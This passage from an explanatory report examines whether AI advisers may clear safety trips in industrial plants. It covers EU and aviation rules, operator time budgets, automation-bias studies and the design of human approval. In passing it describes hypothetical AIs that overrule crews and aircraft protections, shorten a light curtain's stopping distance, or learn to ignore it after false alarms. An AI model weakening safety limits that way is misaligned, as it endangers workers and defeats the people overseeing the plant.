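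In November 2025, EASA turned part of this work into a rule proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It proposes ways to show that machine-learning systems are trustworthy, mainly at Levels 1 and 2. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it. Even then, an AI that overruled both the crew and the aircraft's protections would be at Level 3, and an applicant would have to agree the conditions for it with EASA case by case.

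### What the EU AI Act counts as a safety component

The EU AI Act is binding law and, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second half of the definition matters most for AI advisers. An AI that can reopen the vessel's shutdown valve endangers people when it fails, even if its supplier says that the interlock alone performs the safety function. An AI that only displays a diagnosis is a less certain case, because its errors can cause harm only through a person's decision.

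Only some AI safety components are high-risk, the category with the strict duties. They qualify by two main routes. The first covers components in products that need an independent assessment under listed product laws, such as the EU's rules on pressure equipment. The second covers components used in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A trip-clearing AI could therefore qualify by the second route at a district-heating plant, while at a chemical factory only the first might apply.

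Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI effectively while it is in use. They must understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. For an AI that clears trips, this means someone must be able to close the valve again. The article does not require a person to approve each clearance beforehand, so an operator might not notice a wrong clearance until the pressure is already close to the relief valve's setting.

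Article 14 is hard to apply to an AI that is itself the interlock. Taken literally, the requirement that an operator be able to reverse the AI's output would let the operator reopen a valve that the AI had correctly closed, which a hard interlock is meant to prevent. The Act applies these duties only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a designer could argue that a controlled bypass procedure is enough, and the assessor would have to judge that argument.

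None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for the product route. Meeting IEC 61508 will not automatically satisfy the law, because it is not a harmonised standard, meaning one that gives a product a legal presumption of conformity. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* notes that a maker can still use it to support a declaration of conformity.

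### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers equipment such as the robot cell with the light curtain. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but whether a model that its maker trained once and then froze also qualifies is open to dispute.

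The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act can apply to the same product. The Act sorts product laws into two groups. Its requirements apply directly to products covered by the first group. For products covered by the second, such as aircraft, they mostly take effect through later rules under the product law. The 2024 text placed machinery in the first group. If machinery moved to the second, robot makers would no longer apply Article 14 directly, so they need to check the list as amended in 2026. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply either way.

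Two of those requirements apply directly to clearing a trip. The maker must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. An AI that gradually shortened the light curtain's stopping distance would break this rule, and one that learned to ignore the curtain after a series of false alarms would very likely break it too.

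The other requirement is more permissive. A machine in automatic mode may restart after a stop without anyone's intervention, as long as this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The law would therefore allow the robot that drops a box inside its locked cell to restart at the request of either an AI or a timer, with fixed logic checking the gate and the curtain.

### How close do these texts come to a ban?

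The machinery rule on changing safety limits comes closest to a binding prohibition, but it covers only changes that could create a hazard. A maker who could prove that an AI never cleared a trip during real danger would comply. CISA's warning about language models has no such condition, but it is not binding. The US nuclear guidance on resets from outside the safety system comes closest to an express permission, but only where the safety system itself makes the decision.

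The main argument against AI clearance is therefore the burden of proof. A company that connected an AI to the bypass of a SIL 2 interlock would have to justify using a technique that IEC 61508 does not recommend and show that wrong clearances stayed within the SIL's allowance. If it did both, the general standard would not prohibit the connection. A plant that wants a firm prohibition has to write one into its own safety specification, so that an assessor can check that the wiring and access rights enforce it.

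## When must the final decision go to a human?

A person should make the final decision when nobody could have programmed the right response in advance and there is still time to work it out. On the steam-heated vessel, the interlock usually closes the valve first, and a person decides later whether to reopen it. But asking a person to approve an AI's advice adds less protection than it seems to, because people often accept wrong advice.

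### What fixed logic cannot settle

A person's ability to gather new evidence is a better reason to involve them than any general superiority of human judgement. Suppose a pressure vessel's transmitter reads 14.2 bar and a separate gauge reads 10 bar. A fixed rule can close the valve in response to the higher reading, but the two readings alone don't show which instrument has failed. A person can connect a test gauge and get a third reading.

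Giving the final decision to a human matters even more when a fault fits no known type, because rules and trained programs mostly cover faults that engineers foresaw or recorded. The physicist in Tyler, for example, could not have found the Therac-25's editing fault from a list of fault codes.

Irreversible actions should also need a person's approval, but only if waiting is safer than acting. The Formosa operator could not put the vinyl chloride back into the reactor once he had drained it, so a second person should have had to agree first. Injecting an inhibitor into a runaway reaction is also irreversible and may ruin the batch, but the interlock should do it without waiting for approval because a delay could kill people.

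Where no safe state exists, every option carries a risk that depends on the circumstances. After an engine failure, a crew chooses an airport by comparing distance, weather, runway length and the aircraft's condition. Automatic logic can keep the aircraft steady while they choose.

The remaining case is a choice between harms to different people. Suppose that venting a vessel would protect six operators but send toxic gas towards a school. The earlier calculations put every harm on one scale, but no sensor can measure how much risk the children should bear for the operators' sake. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a surgeon made a similar objection to AI recommendations: "Many of these decisions are based on values and not data."

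But the company can settle that choice with the regulator and the neighbours when it designs the vent, and then build the answer into the logic. People still make the decision, and they have months to consider it rather than the few minutes they would have in an emergency.

### A time budget in minutes

The process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous fault and the harm, if nothing acts. By the time an alarm sounds, some of it has gone. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate what is left as

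time available = (hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of rise.

The operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act within that time. On the vessel, the alarm sounds at 12 bar, and the operator should stop the pressure rising before the interlock trips at 14 bar. The step times below are invented.

| Step | Operator alone | Operator relying on an AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
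| Notice the alarm | 2 min | 2 min |
| Read the separate gauge and find the cause | 7 min | 1 min |
| Decide, with the supervisor | 3 min | 3 min |
| Close the steam valve and see the pressure level off | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 15 min | 9 min |

If the pressure rises at 0.1 bar per minute, the operator has 20 minutes before the interlock trips and can manage without the AI. At 0.2 bar per minute, the operator has 10 minutes, and only the AI-assisted response is fast enough. At the vessel's maximum of 1 bar per minute, the interlock trips after two minutes, when the operator may have only just noticed the alarm. The AI saves six minutes because the operator no longer walks to the gauge, but reading the gauge was the only independent check.

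Industry guidance allows operators more time than these totals. Akintoye and Harrow cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated a distillation column with an alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar, both measured above atmospheric pressure. An operator would have 20 minutes only if the pressure rose no faster than 0.22 bar per minute. When they simulated shutting a valve at the top of the column, the available time was well below the recommended minimum, and they concluded that the alarm could not count as a protection layer.

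The same reasoning changes the first estimate for the steam vessel, which assumed that the operator fails to answer the alarm one time in ten. That assumption is reasonable when the pressure rises slowly. For the fastest rise, the estimate should not count the alarm as protection, and the expected frequency of an unstopped overpressure increases tenfold, to about once in 200,000 years.

The budget also needs a margin for ageing equipment. InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, notes that fouling can slow a sensor's response or make a valve stick. A valve that took 30 seconds to close when new may take longer a few years later, leaving the operator less time.

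After a trip, the time available for a decision depends on how long the process can stay stopped. The steam vessel can stay stopped for days, so whoever decides about the trip has time to test the transmitter properly. If the vessel held a slurry that solidified in four hours, the diagnosis and any repair would have to be finished by then. The plant should work out this second limit in advance, or the shift will discover it while under pressure to restart.

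### How much credit can an operator have?

In British guidance, the credit a plant can claim for an operator's response depends on the quality of everything that supports it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that a plant relies on to prevent or limit a major accident. The safety function for such an alarm consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses to respond. If the plant claims that the function cuts the risk by a factor of up to ten, HSE treats it as a low-integrity safety function. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the whole function, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system under the British edition of IEC 61511.

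EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, from an association of industrial equipment users, sets the same limit. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD), including the operator's action, must be below 0.1. For small values, the PFD is roughly the operator's failure rate plus the equipment's. If the operator fails one time in ten, even a perfect alarm cannot support a claimed risk reduction above a factor of 10. If operators failed 4% of the time and the equipment 3%, the PFD would be about 0.07, a risk reduction factor of about 14. HSE's best figure for an operator, one failure in a hundred, limits the claim to a factor of 100.

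For a plant to claim a risk reduction factor above ten for an operator's response to an alarm, HSE cites EEMUA's guidance that the alarm system should meet SIL 1 or SIL 2 and be independent of the process control system, unless that system is also safety-related. The alarm should have the highest priority and stay on view for as long as it is active. The operator needs training in a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the plant has to state and verify the operator workload and performance it assumes.

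Too many alarms can undermine a human's ability to make the final decision. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) listed alarm flood among the safety issues in the 2022 Ohio fire.

The requirement for an invariant response matters most for AI advice. An operator can practise closing a steam valve whenever a particular alarm sounds. Deciding whether an AI has correctly called a trip spurious takes a different judgement each time, so a plant cannot use HSE's figures for it. A person is most needed where no fixed response exists, but that is also where a plant has the least basis for claiming a reliability figure. The plant should therefore keep the equipment in its safe state while the person decides, instead of counting the person as another protection layer.

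### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that an automated system doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Most recent experiments on this come from medicine.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measured how much radiologists trusted a supposed AI, not how well a real one performs.

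People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered advice. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of those.

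Pilots can also overlook something that the AI leaves out. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 professional pilots, in four groups of eight, who had to divert because their destination had closed. The software recommended Hanover but had no data on the traffic that made Hanover a poor choice. Six of the eight pilots who saw only a recommendation chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Another group saw continuous highlights of possible problems at each airport instead of a recommendation, and four of them made the same mistake. With such small groups, only the difference between the recommendation-only group and the group without AI was statistically significant.

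There is less evidence for control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports participants' ratings of how much they trusted the AI's suggestions and how much workload these added. Such ratings help designers, but they cannot show whether an operator would catch a wrong suggestion.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with little stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that looked almost the same as those of doctors without it. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but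 it does not show how those doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

AI advice can also help on balance. Mastrianni and colleagues gave trauma clinicians simulated cases under time pressure and made a quarter of the AI recommendations wrong. The clinicians still made more correct decisions with the AI's information and recommendations than without AI. This kind of average is a suitable measure when both kinds of error do similar harm. For decisions to lift a trip, how people respond to the wrong recommendations matters most.

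The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on it as inconsistent. The effort needed to correct the AI may matter more. In an experiment with 2,784 people, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected the AI's errors less often when doing so took extra work.

Evidence for lost skill is weaker still. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that doctors who treat a language model as an answer engine may lose the habit of forming their own hypotheses, but it presents this as a concern rather than a measured loss. Plant operators could also lose skill, because the vessel trips only about once in two years and they would get almost no practice if an AI diagnosed its trips.

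### What an approver is worth

Suppose an AI recommends clearing trips and a person must approve each recommendation. Let *w* again be the share of real trips that the AI wrongly wants to clear, and *c* the share of those errors that the approver stops. Then

PFD(with approver) = PFD + (1 − PFD) × *w* × (1 − *c*).

For an interlock with a PFD of 0.002 and an AI that is wrong about 2% of real trips, an approver who stops 80% of the errors gives

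0.002 + 0.998 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.006.

If the approver stops half of them, the result is 0.012, which is outside SIL 2. The approver has to stop at least 60% to stay within it.

| AI errors stopped | Source of the figure | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No approver | 0.022 | SIL 1 |
| 20% | Least experienced radiologists | 0.018 | SIL 1 |
| 46% | Most experienced radiologists | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
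| 50% | Assumed | 0.012 | SIL 1 |
| 62% | Doctors in Pakistan (estimate) | 0.0096 | Just within SIL 2 |
| 80% | Assumed | 0.006 | SIL 2 |

Reading a mammogram differs from diagnosing a pressure trip, so the medical figures show only that 80% is an ambitious assumption. Even if that assumption holds, the protection fails three times as often as the interlock would alone. The arrangement is an improvement only for a plant that already lets operators clear trips on their own judgement.

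A plant can measure *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that the approver catches, far more easily than the AI's error rate, by inserting wrong recommendations in drills. An approver who caught only 80% of them would have a 4% chance of catching 14 in a row, so catching all 14 is fair evidence of a rate above 80%. The drills would also give approvers some of the practice they lose when the AI is in use. However, people who expect a test pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night shift, so drills can overstate *c*.

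### Why the AI's own account is not a second opinion

The formula assumes that the approver's chance of catching an error does not depend on why the AI made it. In the earlier reactor example, the AI called a real trip spurious because a control sensor read low. An approver who checked the control screen would see the same false reading and have good reason to agree.

For this fault, *c* is close to zero however careful the approver is. If it lies behind one real overpressure in ten and the AI is wrong each time, the PFD is about 0.1. Now suppose that the approver has to read a mechanical gauge on the vessel, and that this reading misleads one time in twenty. The PFD falls to

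0.002 + 0.998 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.007.

The gauge improves safety more here than a more careful approver would, because it keeps an error by the AI from causing the approver to make one too.

Asking the AI to explain itself does not break that link. An explanation can be clear and match the data even when the data are wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. An operator who would have to trace a diagnosis through 40 sensor trends to check it is therefore likely to accept the AI's summary.

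### How to make the approval real

The approver should take the independent reading and record a provisional answer before the AI's recommendation appears. The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues partly supports this order. In 31 decisions, clinicians had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they changed only two of those answers. In another 12 decisions, they first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and half of those answers were wrong. The comparison is not a fair test, since clinicians may have answered late because the case was harder. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among pilots who were given a recommendation. The only two who thought of the traffic at Hanover had set the recommendation aside and reasoned for themselves.

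Answering first also makes people hold on to their own mistakes. When a correct recommendation contradicted a clinician's earlier answer, clinicians switched to it in only 15 of 66 cases. On the vessel, an operator who had decided that a trip was spurious might ignore an AI that classified it as real. The valve should stay closed unless the operator and the AI both judge the trip spurious, so that an error by either one alone can lead only to lost production.

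The approver should also have to state a reason. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that users became better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when software prompted them with reflective questions. For the vessel, the form could have fields for the gauge reading, the time, and what would have to be true for the AI to be wrong. A reason copied from the AI's report should not count.

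Refusing should take less effort than approving. If the operator can accept the AI's diagnosis with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form makes the dangerous answer easier. The operator should be able to keep the valve closed by pressing one button, and should have to give the reading and the reason only to open it.

A second approver helps if they examine the evidence separately. Two approvers who each independently stop 80% of the errors would together stop 96%, which reduces the PFD to 0.0028. If the second hears only the first one's conclusion and catches just a fifth of the errors the first missed, the PFD is 0.0052, hardly better than with one approver. At Delaware City, both operators had a key but only one looked at the reactor. One of the pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* said captains avoid this by withholding their own opinion and letting the first officer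 speak first, "so that there is redundancy".

Who makes the final decision also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. Training or selection could explain the difference, so the result does not show that a plant could train its operators to be as cautious.

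Another AI can prompt a person to check the advice, but it cannot serve as the second person. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, averaged over three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two aids, but *Engaging with AI* found that displaying past performance probably led people to rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong. The rating for each answer may therefore account for most of the improvement. On the vessel, however, the rating would still be green if all three models read the faulty control sensor.

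Finally, the request to clear the trip needs an expiry time. In the trauma experiment, clinicians did not answer in time in 8 of 816 decisions, and control-room operators may miss more during a shift change. If nobody answers within, say, 30 minutes, the request should lapse and the valve should stay closed. An approval should also lapse if nobody uses it within a few minutes, because the reading it was based on will be out of date.

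An unanswered request for a human decision is harder to handle when the system's fallback state is safe only for a limited time. For example, an insulin pump that has returned to its preset rate eventually has to sound an alarm that continues until the user or someone nearby responds.
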